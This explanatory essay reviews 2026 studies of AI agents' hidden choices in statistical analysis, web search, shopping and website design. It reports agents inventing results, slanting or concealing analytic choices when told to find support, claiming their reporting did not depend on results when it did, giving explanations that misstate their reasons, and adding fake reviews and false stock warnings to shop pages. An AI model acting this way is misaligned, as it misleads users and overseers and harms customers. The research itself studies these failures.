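Researchers call the set of defensible analyses a "garden of forking paths", and each choice in it a fork. A *multiverse analysis* follows many of the paths and reports the spread of results. A *many-analyst study* gives the same data and question to independent teams and compares their answers.

In the best-known of these studies, which Nate Breznau and colleagues published in 2022, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Analysts also disagreed in a larger project, described in the Max Planck Institute's *Same Data, Different Results*, in which 457 analysts reanalyzed the data from 100 studies, five to a study. Most of the new analyses confirmed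 the original studies' main claims, but all of a study's analysts reached the original result in only about a third of cases.

### Five thousand analyses by agents

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with agents. They used three datasets, with one hypothesis for each:

- Soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier many-analyst study of the same data, 20 of 29 human teams had found significant evidence of this.
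- AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer. The data came from a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.
- People who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their positions on policy. The data came from a long-running survey of American voters.

The researchers specified the exact quantity to estimate, so that agents could not disagree just by answering different questions. They let the agents decide how to clean the data and handle missing values, what to adjust for and which method to use. The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent also had one of five personas, which are opening instructions that set an attitude. One persona was neutral, one was sceptical of the hypothesis and one expected it to hold. A fourth told the agent to search for the strongest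 defensible support for the hypothesis. The fifth and most extreme told it to maximise the support by any means and not to mention this in the report.

In trial runs, some agents had invented results, and others had recited the published soccer findings from memory. Bertran and his co-authors therefore had another AI, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It scored the work on 13 criteria, such as whether the agent had estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the analysis. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

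Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The researchers traced the spread to ordinary choices, including how many variables to adjust for, which kind of regression to use and whether to pool the election years. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme persona than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on the programming trial. Merely doubting or expecting the hypothesis made a modest difference. The choice of model mattered a good deal on the soccer and programming questions, and less on television news.

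The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most extreme instruction and 23% of runs under the neutral instruction, which narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it rejected 18% of that model's runs, compared with 48% for one of the Qwen models. Some of that difference may come from a bias toward familiar work.

The neutral runs are better evidence of silent choices than the 66-point gap. On the television question, p-values varied widely even under the neutral persona, and a person who asks once sees only one of them. The gap is not evidence of silent choices, because a person who tells an agent to find support has chosen the slant herself.

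### Agents with opposing beliefs

A person can also reveal her opinion without asking for any particular result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether this alone changes the answer. They chose a disputed question from each of four fields: the effect of immigration on support for welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index.

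For each question, the researchers wrote two personas with opposing beliefs and ran 20 agents with each, which gave 160 reports. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, looking at the results after each round, and then chose one of the 100 analyses to report.

Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it reduces support. The two groups' average estimates of the effect of each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population differed by 2.0 points of welfare support. Among 42 of Breznau's human teams with similarly opposed views, the difference was 2.8 points. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real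 link between immigration and welfare support, the two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points. Opposing beliefs also led agents to report diverging results on the other three questions.

Bertran and colleagues had shown that results vary and that instructions can shift them. Miao and colleagues recorded how the shift happens by logging every analysis. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap between their results grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report.

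For example, both agents in one pair ran a simple regression and got nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries had distorted the estimate and decided to adjust for them. Reporting a consistent pattern and suspecting a distortion are both good practice, but only the pro-immigration agent saw a reason to doubt the estimate.

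This experiment pressed beliefs on the agents more insistently than a user's passing remark would. The immigration personas told agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible, and the task instructions reminded them of their perspective at the start of every round. Alizadeh and colleagues found a smaller effect when they ran Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, 20 times each on the same immigration question. An anti-immigration persona changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The effect may have been larger in the first experiment because its agents had to choose one headline result from 100, which gave them more chances to favour their assigned belief.

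An explicit order to find support for the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code. It declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. Its estimates hardly changed, so a reader who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. The agents mostly changed the verdict by leaving out the rule for deriving it from the estimates, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant.

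### Why a check for soundness misses the problem

Miao and colleagues had a different company's model, GPT-5.4, review all 160 reports for major errors. The results above include only the 86% that passed. They also gave 40 of the analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, with three reviewers for each analysis. A majority of the reviewers passed 31 of the 40, including analyses from both sides of each question. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so there is no clear boundary between sound and unsound analyses. They worked from structured summaries about as detailed as a published paper, not from the code.

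A better reviewer would not solve the problem. Under the instructions, an analysis was acceptable if a competent researcher could defend it, and a different defensible choice did not count as a mistake. All three analyses of the bookkeeping course might pass that test. A reviewer who receives the £15 report can check the arithmetic and confirm that analysts often leave out dropouts, but she cannot tell whether the agent left them out before or after it saw how they affected the average. As with Rickman's care summaries, each report can be acceptable on its own, with the slant visible only across many of them.

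Selection can also make a sound test misleading. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effects. The chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent reports only that test, the p-value is much weaker evidence than it appears, even if the code is correct. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four recent agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a test with a 5% false-positive rate. In some experiments, the agents' choice of what to report depended strongly on the results, though they claimed it did not.

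In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses about stock trading on the same ten years of data. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. The spread shrank substantially after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because the agents imitated the choices in those reports. A reader might mistake that agreement for confirmation.

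### Decisions that a checklist leaves out

One remedy would be a list of choices that every agent has to declare, but such a list can miss many decisions. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the decisions from their soccer runs into 21 fixed categories. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, examined 207 of those runs and found that 33% of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of the categories.

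Their alternative is to build the list from the code.

ForkSCOPE is a set of programs and fixed prompts for language models, and it works in stages:

1. A model goes through each script and marks every line as part of a decision or not. It then links each decision to any sentence in the written report that mentions it.
2. It merges different descriptions of the same action. Two actions count as the same if swapping them would not change what the analysis did.
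3. It groups the actions into forks by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in one script. If she could not, they are rival options at the same fork.
4. A person settles the cases that the evidence leaves unclear, with the relevant code in view.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of the agents' analyses and 19 by human teams. They found 317 forks, of which 17 were common and seriously contested. They also compared the most frequently reached decision points with the list from Bertran's team. About 60% had no match on that list, including several that more than half of the analyses reached. For example, some agents had switched off all software warnings or tried out analyses in code they did not hand over.

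Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. This figure is rough, because it about doubled when a different model did the reading.

Small decisions can change an analysis's conclusion. In the soccer data, the best single predictor of whether an agent found bias was how it calculated standard errors, which set the margin of error around an estimate. The width of that margin can determine whether the estimate counts as statistically significant. How the agent handled players with no skin-tone rating, and those rated in the middle, also helped predict its conclusion. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the choices at random. Balaji and colleagues describe a case where an unlisted decision shifted the conclusion, but they do not show that unlisted decisions generally matter more than listed ones.

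Alizadeh and colleagues found similar gaps when they asked agents to reproduce a published study of immigration. For instance, neither the article nor its supplement explained what the researchers had entered under self-employment for people outside the labour force. Agents filled four such gaps in different ways, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents. When given the original code, the agents reproduced the results exactly.

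### A cheap map of the alternatives

The human studies support the defense that AI did not create this discretion and makes it much easier to see. Human analysts leave a poor record of their choices. Balaji and colleagues note that in Breznau's study, the factors the researchers could identify left 95.2% of the variation between results unexplained. ForkSCOPE recovered about 64% of an analysis's decisions from the text of agents' reports, but only 53% from human teams' reports. Agents are also not obviously less varied than people. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods, while Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. Both produced estimates broadly in line with the human ones.

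Gao and Xiao modelled their trading experiment on a study that took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Their experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. They then had agents map alternative analyses for ten published studies, at tens of dollars per study. The share of valid alternatives in which a main finding kept its direction and stayed statistically significant ranged from 0 to 78%. The choices most able to overturn a finding were largely missing from the published text. However, an AI agent decided which alternatives were valid, and in three of the ten studies it rejected the original researchers' main choice.

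Miao and colleagues turn such a map into a number, the *m-value*. Let *t* be a reported result and *T* the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. Then

*m*(*t*) = 2 × min{*P*(*T* ≤ *t*), *P*(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

An m-value is similar to a p-value, but it is based on varying the analysis of the same data rather than repeating the same analysis on new data. If 2% of the defensible analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.04, which means the reported result is unusual.

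For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used 4,392 agent-produced analyses that had passed review, at a cost of about $100. An m-value measures how unusual an analysis is among those the agents produced, not whether it is right. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. Among the statistically significant human results, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also mean that some experts used a better method that agents rarely try. Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of options than human teams had.

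A map also helps only if somebody makes one. The personnel manager asked one agent one question, and unless her software shows alternative answers by default, she has no reason to suspect that two others exist.

### Value-laden or merely variable

All of these experiments measure how much an analytic choice changes the result. An effect on the result does not by itself make the choice value-laden. That depends on whether the options serve different interests or aims, and the dataset does not contain that information.

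An analytic choice can have a large effect on results without appearing to wrong anyone. When Gao and Xiao's agents estimated the yearly growth in trading volume, the choice between counting the shares traded and counting their value in dollars accounted for 95% of the variation between their estimates. These are different quantities, and a reader can use either if she knows which one she has.

The choice of standard errors in the soccer study is partly technical and partly a value judgment. The same referee appears in many records, and an analysis that treats those records as unrelated will overstate the evidence. But several acceptable methods remain, and a more cautious one lowers the risk of wrongly accusing referees while raising the risk of missing real discrimination against players.

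In the immigration study, analyses that measured the share of foreign-born residents mostly found that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those that measured recent arrivals tended toward the opposite result. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs had about twice the odds of measuring recent arrivals. Both measures are legitimate, but choosing one over the other favours one side of a political dispute.

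A choice that moves the estimate in a politically charged study is not always a value judgment, because the question sometimes determines which measure to use. If a minister asks how voters respond to new arrivals, an analyst should measure new arrivals, whichever side benefits. The choice becomes a value judgment when the question leaves the measure open. "Does immigration reduce support for welfare?" doesn't specify how to measure immigration, and "Did the course raise pay?" could be about the people who finished or about everyone who signed up.

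It also matters whether a choice varies at random or follows a consistent pattern. If agents left out dropouts in half of their runs, some firms would overrate their courses and others would not. Gao and Xiao found that each family of models consistently favored particular measures. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex departed from human teams in the same direction when combining several survey questions into one score. Consistent patterns like these do not cancel out across firms. If many firms used a model that routinely dropped people who did not finish, all of their evaluations would leave out workers whose shifts clashed with the classes.

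## Sources and products picked by search agents

The personnel manager who asked about the bookkeeping course chose the payroll file herself, but an agent that searches the web chooses its own evidence before making any of the analytic choices that can substantially change a result. Agents follow similar steps when they shop, and in both kinds of task the person who gave the instructions never hears about most of the items the agent considers.

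### From query to choice

Suppose a mother asks an agent, "Does homework help seven-year-olds?" and later tells it, "Buy a desk lamp for my daughter's room, under $40." For each request, the agent writes a search query, gets a list of results, opens some of them, picks one or more, and stops searching.

| Step | Homework | Desk lamp | What the mother does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words a query | "benefits of homework primary school" | "best desk lamp for kids" | What other words would have found |
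| Receives candidates | Ten titles with short extracts | Ten listings | The list and its order |
| Opens some | Four studies | Two product pages | The candidates it passed over |
| Picks | Three studies to cite | One lamp | The items it read and rejected |
| Stops | After the fourth study | At the first lamp that will do | What another search would have added |

Someone who shops for a lamp herself sees the ones she rejects. She might notice that a sturdier lamp costs $6 more and consider whether it's worth it. If an agent picks the lamp for her, it may be perfectly good, but she can't tell by looking at it that a sturdier one was available. Similarly, a research agent's report on homework lists the studies the agent cited but not the ones it left unopened. Some research agents display their queries as they work, which helps a little, but users still can't learn from the queries what the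 unopened studies found.

The steps also affect one another. An agent that happens to read a study favourable to homework first may then search for reasons why homework works, and find more favourable studies.

### Accurate citations from a lopsided sample

Suppose the agent could reach twelve studies of homework, six finding that it helps and six finding that it does not. If each favourable study scores +1 and each unfavourable one −1, the average is 0. The agent opens three favourable studies and one unfavourable one, which average +0.5, and reports that homework probably helps. The mother could check every citation and find it accurate, but the report would still mislead her because the four studies the agent read do not represent the twelve it could have read.

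Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measure this gap by fixing a pool of documents in advance and scoring each one from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. The average score for the whole pool, called the candidate-pool target, represents what the available evidence supports. The average for the documents the agent read, called the Opened Mean, represents what those documents would lead it to conclude. In the homework example, these are 0 and 0.5.

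In one test, the researchers gave 36 debatable claims to Open Deep Research, a public agent that searches, reads and writes a cited report. They replaced its web search with a fixed set of documents. Each run had two versions, one with supporting documents ranked first and one with opposing documents ranked first. Both versions began with the same query and used the same random draws, so any difference came from the order. After two documents, the Opened Means of the two versions differed by an average of 0.58 on a 2-point scale. By the fourth search, the agent's queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs, and it had read a different sequence of documents in 75%.

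This was a stress test, since a search engine would rarely sort its results by conclusion. In 49% of searches in the test, the first two documents pointed in a different direction (for, against or neutral) from the pool as a whole. That figure is less serious than it sounds, because two documents that each score +1 or −1 can only average −1, 0 or +1, so even an agent that picked at random would often miss the pool's direction. The effect of the order is better evidence, because order would not affect a reader who sampled the pool fairly.

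### Estimating what the whole pool supports

Xiao and colleagues also tried to recover the pool's average from a single lopsided search. Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), first uses a statistical model to predict every document's score before the search. During the search, software logs how likely the agent was to pick each document. When the agent opens one, the method compares its actual score with the prediction and gives the difference more weight if the agent was unlikely to open it.

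Let *N* be the number of documents in the pool, *K* the maximum number of rounds, and *ḡ* the average predicted score. In round *t* the agent opens a document with real score *y*ₜ and predicted score *g*ₜ. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that it would pick this document, and *s*ₜ the probability that the search would last that long. Then the estimate is

*ḡ* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*y*ₜ − *g*ₜ) / (*N* × *p*ₜ × *s*ₜ).

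With twelve studies and a fixed number of rounds, random picking would give each study a probability of 1/12 and a weight of 1. A study's prediction error counts a third as much if the agent had a 1/4 chance of opening it, and twice as much if the chance was 1/24. Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, even when the predictions are poor, as long as the logged probabilities are correct and the agent could have opened any document. But the estimate is very noisy after only a few documents, so in practice they keep roughly half of the correction.

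CESS was tested on Open Deep Research and on 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. In the medical test, two small open models searched for four rounds. The table compares CESS with two simpler estimates. "Error" is the average distance from the pool's true average, and "effect of order" is how far the estimate moves when the ranking is reversed.

| Test | Measure | Opened documents only | Predictions only | CESS |
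|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews | Error | 0.174 | 0.257 | 0.158 |
| Medical reviews | Effect of order | 0.245 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Debatable claims | Error | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Debatable claims | Effect of order | 0.585 | 0 | 0.075 |

CESS had the lowest error in both tests. On the debatable claims, the predictions about unread documents did almost as well on their own, so most of the improvement there came from having those predictions at all. When Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simpler method at equal accuracy, CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 of 28 settings, and they detected no difference in the other 18.

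If the agent could not have opened some documents, perhaps because of a paywall, the method gives a range instead of a single number. Let *ρ* be the share of the pool that was inaccessible and *r* the average score of the rest. The pool's average then lies between (1 − *ρ*)*r* − *ρ* and (1 − *ρ*)*r* + *ρ*. If 30% of the homework studies were inaccessible and the others averaged +0.4, the pool's average could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.58, so the agent could read every study it had access to and still not know whether the evidence favours homework.

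A corrected estimate cannot show how much the agent's choices mattered, because a good correction brings every search back to the same pool average, even if two agents read opposite evidence. To measure the effect of those choices, Xiao and colleagues varied them in 4,800 searches on 200 medical questions. They either let the agent choose documents or picked them at random, and either let it decide when to stop or made it run for ten rounds. When they repeated a question, the effect of the agent's document choices was fairly consistent (a correlation of about 0.68 across runs, where 1 would mean perfect consistency), while the effect of its stopping decisions was close to noise (about 0.10).

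The mother could not run this audit on her own agent, because it searched the open web instead of a fixed pool and she has no log of its probabilities. The pool's average is also not a neutral answer to her question. Xiao and colleagues weight every document equally, so a small study counts as much as a large one, though they allow for other weightings. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the pool. Studies of test scores would suit a parent worried about reading, but they leave out sleep and family evenings, which another parent might care about more.

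### A preference for certain websites

Search agents also respond to where an item comes from. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly works. The agents searched the web and received up to ten results at a time, each with a title, some text and a web address. The researchers treated each website as a source. The requests did not cover news, so the results don't show whether agents favor particular newspapers.

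A website's items might be picked more often just because they are better or appear higher in the list. To rule this out, Song and colleagues had another model judge which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing where the item came from. They then compared only items from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. They also reran each list in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in every position.

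From these comparisons they calculated a rating *β* for each website, with the average website at 0. The preference score is

*τ* = (e^*β* − 1) / (e^*β* + 1 + *ν*e^(*β*/2)),

where *ν* reflects how often the agent picks both items or neither. A *τ* of 0.10 means that the agent picks items from that website 10 percentage points more often than items from an average one.

All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in each of the three areas, and their preferences were largely the same. All of them preferred Walmart, with scores of 11 to 25 points, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred the hotel site Booking.com, while half of the 12 models avoided its competitor Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

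These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues paired items so that only one met a given requirement, and counted the cases in which the agent picked only one of the two. When the worse item came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it avoided, the agent picked the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and areas). It did so 2% of the time when the websites were swapped, and 19% of the time when the model neither preferred nor avoided the two websites. So someone who asks for a dimmable lamp may get one that doesn't dim because the dimmable one was on a website the model avoids.

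Items that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways, so the researchers also showed the agent pairs of items with their original sources and then with the sources swapped, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. In shopping, the agent chose the same products 19 to 65 percentage points more often when they carried the preferred website's name. The difference was 9 to 21 points for scholarly works and 2.5 to 24 points for hotels, though the hotel result was not significant for every model. In a separate test, hiding the sources weakened the preferences but did not remove them, so part of the preference probably reflects real differences between the items.

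Relying on a website's name can be reasonable. A shopper may learn something from it about returns or counterfeits that the listing leaves out, and a reader may learn something about peer review from a publisher's name. The experiment shows that the name itself changes the choice, but not whether it should. The mother, though, didn't ask for a lamp from a shop the model favors, and a seller on a website that models avoid can lose the sale even with a better lamp.

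### How a preference for a source arises

A model can learn to favour a shop without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with made-up shop names. The training rewarded the models only for choosing the product that better met the request. In one version, the better product carried a particular shop's name 80% of the time. After that training, the models picked that shop's product 70 to 75% of the time when both products met the request equally well, compared with about half the time before. They had learned to treat the shop's name as a sign of quality.

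The same experiment suggests that training can remedy a model's bias toward a particular shop. The three models initially chose Amazon over other shops in 54 to 63% of evenly matched pairs. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it in 50 to 52%.

Most people who use an agent can't retrain it, so Song and colleagues also tried changing what it reads. When a listing had no price, agents sometimes justified choosing the preferred shop by saying it is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preferred shop's share of choices by 3 to 28 percentage points in all five models tested. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred shop about 94% of the time.

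Telling the agent that the source had no relation to the price changed almost nothing. Telling it that the *other* shop was usually cheap worked better, with reductions of 7 to 23 points. But this replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and whoever writes the instruction has to know which shop the agent is biased against.

### The top of the list

Song and colleagues rotated their lists because an item's position can affect whether an agent picks it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the listings 77% of the time. The experiment used a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products between runs and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, which let them measure the effect of each separately.

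With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could have roughly doubled its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could have raised the price by only about 17%. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 43% with Gemini, 24% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" tag slightly lowered the chance of selection with all three models, while an extra tenth of a star in the rating raised it from 10% to between 15% and 20%.

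Telling the agents not to let position influence them made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row. Telling them to ignore position and put price first made all three much more sensitive to price, but position still had some effect. The agents were apparently much better at following a stated preference about lamps than at ignoring position when told to.

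These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The preference for a position on the page can even reverse between versions of one model. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly avoided products in the top row, but its replacement favoured them. A shopper whose agent received that update would have had no reason to think her shopping had changed.

### Cheap and popular by default

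*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how agents choose products and services. The researchers built replicas of six websites, including Amazon, Yelp and Airbnb, and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or booking a hotel. In some runs, the instruction described a user, Sarah, who held a general value such as frugality or tradition. In others, Sarah had a specific preference, such as vegan food or luxury. In the remaining runs, the agent received only the task, with no description of what the user valued. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent never reached the final page, which left 427.

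Without guidance, the agents tended to choose low-priced and popular items. Every carton of milk and pair of headphones they bought was among the cheapest 40% available. The shoes they bought cost $44.26 on average, compared with $50.09 for all suitable pairs. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned affordability, and when they couldn't clearly choose by price, they tended to go by ratings. The price figures come from very few purchases, since there were only 55 unguided runs across all 14 tasks, but they show that an agent can have a price preference without instructions about price.

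Stating a value did change the agents' behavior. When Sarah cared about other people and nature, they tended to choose organic products, and when she valued tradition, they looked for family-owned businesses. But discount and bestseller badges often interfered. When Sarah was frugal, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge and described the purchase as frugal, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less.

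Agents also took about half as many steps in tasks with badges. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so this partly compares different tasks, but the effect held when Gebreegziabher and colleagues adjusted for the type of task. Runs whose outcome matched the stated value were on average almost two steps longer than runs whose outcome contradicted it. This correlation doesn't show that making an agent search for longer would improve its choices.

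The agents' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. One agent wrote that it would look for a family-owned or long-established café because Sarah valued tradition. Some agents with this goal then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. If the mother asked her agent why it chose the lamp, it might cite values of hers that had little to do with the purchase, so she would learn more from seeing the lamps it rejected.

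### Arbitrary habits and value-laden choices

When an agent chooses a cheaper lamp over a more durable one, the choice is value-laden because the lamps serve different aims, and sensible people choose either. A family that expects to move next year may want the cheaper lamp, while a family that hates throwing things away may want the one that lasts. By contrast, if the agent buys a different lamp when researchers shuffle the page, its choice depended on position, which nobody would defend as a reason to buy a lamp.

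Favouring a type of seller or publisher involves a value judgment for a similar reason. An agent that prefers papers from established publishers lowers the risk of citing something unreliable but raises the risk of missing good work published elsewhere. How to balance those risks depends on what the reader needs. A parent deciding about homework may be content with well-known journals, while a researcher checking for neglected evidence would want lesser-known sources. The preference also affects authors and small publishers, who have no say in how the agent searches.

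Trusting an "Overall Pick" badge is harder to classify. It is reasonable if the badge reflects quality, but it also replaces the shopper's judgment with the shop's.

An agent's habit can serve a shop's interests even when the habit is arbitrary. Real shopping sites seldom list products in random order, and a shop that sells its top positions will profit from any agent that favours them. Affonso simulated a market in which the platform and the sellers learned by trial and error to exploit such biases, and consumers' benefit (quality minus price) fell by 37.1%. The shopping agent in that simulation was a fixed formula, not a language model, so the result illustrates the effect but does not forecast its size.

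The mother's instruction specified the kind of product, the room and the highest price. An agent that takes the first suitable lamp and one that takes the cheapest both depart from what she might have chosen, and she would have trouble telling from the lamp alone which rule the agent followed. The two problems need different fixes. A developer can correct a preference for the top row without asking her anything, by running the choice with the list in several orders, much as Song and colleagues did. Reordering the list won't find the right balance between price and durability, because that depends on whether she wants the lamp to last until her daughter leaves home.

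## Tradeoffs in websites and software

AI systems now make many of a website's design choices, which can include the badges and page positions that sway shopping agents. Someone who wants to open an online shop can describe it in a few sentences and get working pages back. She can look at the pages before customers do, so she has a better chance of noticing a choice the AI made than the mother had with her lamp. But the site also depends on code, stored data and other companies' services, which she doesn't see on the screen.

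### Asking for more sales

In an early experiment, reported in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people with some programming knowledge to build web pages for an invented shoe shop using the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Ten made a product catalogue, and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes to get more customers to buy the shop's own shoe, "The Schu", or join the newsletter.

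The researchers wanted ChatGPT to make the design decisions, so they discarded sessions in which the person made them. A request could not mention a design element such as a button, an operation such as enlarging it, or a word such as "force". A request such as "We need to get more people to buy our product" was acceptable.

Deceptive designs, also known as dark patterns, make free and informed choices harder. Fourteen of the 20 pages had none in their first version. After the two rounds of changes, all 20 had at least one, with an average of five per page and a maximum of nine.

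Some checkouts came with the newsletter box already ticked. A customer who doesn't notice it joins the mailing list, so the shop gains an address and she gets email she never asked for. Other pages showed reviews from invented customers, which helps sell The Schu but harms shoppers and the other brands in the catalogue. Several displayed warnings that a shoe was nearly sold out, although ChatGPT had no stock figures. A shopper who believes such a warning has less time to compare prices. Krauß and colleagues point out that some of these patterns violate European law, which puts the shop owner at risk too.

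ChatGPT described its changes quite openly, writing for example that a countdown timer would "create a fear of missing out". In the 20 conversations, the researchers found only one caution about possible harm, which was that pre-ticking the newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". That caution protects the shop's reputation more than the customer. Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked directly about morality, four participants criticised the fake reviews or the pressure on customers. The participants had no real shop, which may partly explain why so few objected.

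These choices were only partly hidden. An owner who reads the page can see the reviews, and she knows that no customer wrote them. But ChatGPT presented the choices as improvements, without mentioning that she was trading her customers' interests for sales.

The averages from Krauß and colleagues also include some designs that an honest shop might use, such as discounts and listing the shop's own shoe first on the page. The fake reviews are much harder to defend.

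Other models did the same. When the researchers reused five participants' requests, Gemini 1.5 Flash produced up to two patterns per page and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced between two and six. In one case, Claude added what it called "aggressive tactics" and then warned about ethical and legal problems.

### The same patterns without a sales target

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, tested whether AI models use pressure tactics when nobody asks for them. The researchers had four models generate 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a page for cancelling a membership. The instruction either left out whose interests mattered, listed nine business goals such as maximising revenue, or listed seven principles of usability. Designers then checked all 1,080 results.

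When the instructions mentioned no interests, 52.5% of the components contained at least one deceptive design. Adding business goals raised this to 68.3%. Adding usability principles lowered it to 46.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The type of component mattered more than the instruction. All 72 banners advertising deals had at least one deceptive design, compared with 5.6% of search panels. Some cancellation pages let customers pause their membership but not end it.

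The 52.5% covers mild cases as well as serious ones. The most common tactic was colour, such as a red button meant to hurry the customer. Chen and colleagues judged the designs partly by the explanations they asked each model to give. A button could count as deceptive because the model wrote that red creates urgency. A person who picked the same red would leave no such record, so it is hard to compare the models with human designers. Krauß and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 11.1% of 11,000 shopping sites contain deceptive designs, but that estimate uses a narrower list of patterns.

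A likely cause is how developers train the models. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models learn from web pages, many of them manipulative, and may reproduce a dark pattern as an ordinary convention. Further training often rewards code that passes automatic tests, and code for a countdown timer with a false deadline can pass them all.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with three other instructions. The best one listed 12 human values, including privacy and autonomy. Models given this instruction produced deceptive designs in 38.9% of components, compared with 54.2% of the same types of component when the instruction mentioned no interests. However, the differences between the instructions were not statistically significant, and nearly all of the improvement came from one of the two models tested. So it seems easier to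 push a model toward the shop's interests than toward the customer's. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

One of the most common problems in the second study was a missing privacy policy. Over 66% of the membership sign-up forms and 51% of the account forms that asked for personal information had none. A shop owner can spot a false review by reading the page, but she will only notice a missing privacy policy if she already knows there should be one.

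### Choices behind the page

Suppose a baker tells a coding agent, "Make a site where customers can order birthday cakes and pay online." The agent has to decide which fields to put on the order form. The form needs the name to write on the cake and a collection date. If the agent also adds a field for the child's date of birth, the baker can send a reminder next year, but her database will then hold several hundred children's dates of birth.

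The agent also decides how long the site keeps old orders. Keeping them helps with refunds and accounting, while deleting them limits the damage if someone hacks the site. If the agent writes no code to delete old orders, the database keeps them all. The baker places a test order, sees it arrive and approves the site. She has no reason to think about how long it will keep orders.

Some hidden choices involve security. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) studies "vibe coding", in which people describe a whole application in ordinary language and let an agent write it. It warns that agents decide, without much human review, where to put trust boundaries, the points where a program stops trusting incoming data. If the baker's site accepts whatever price the customer's browser sends, a customer with some technical skill can buy a cake for a penny. That is a mistake,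 not a value judgment, because no honest person gains from it. But how long a customer stays logged in is a real tradeoff, because a long login saves her from retyping her password but exposes her account on a shared computer.

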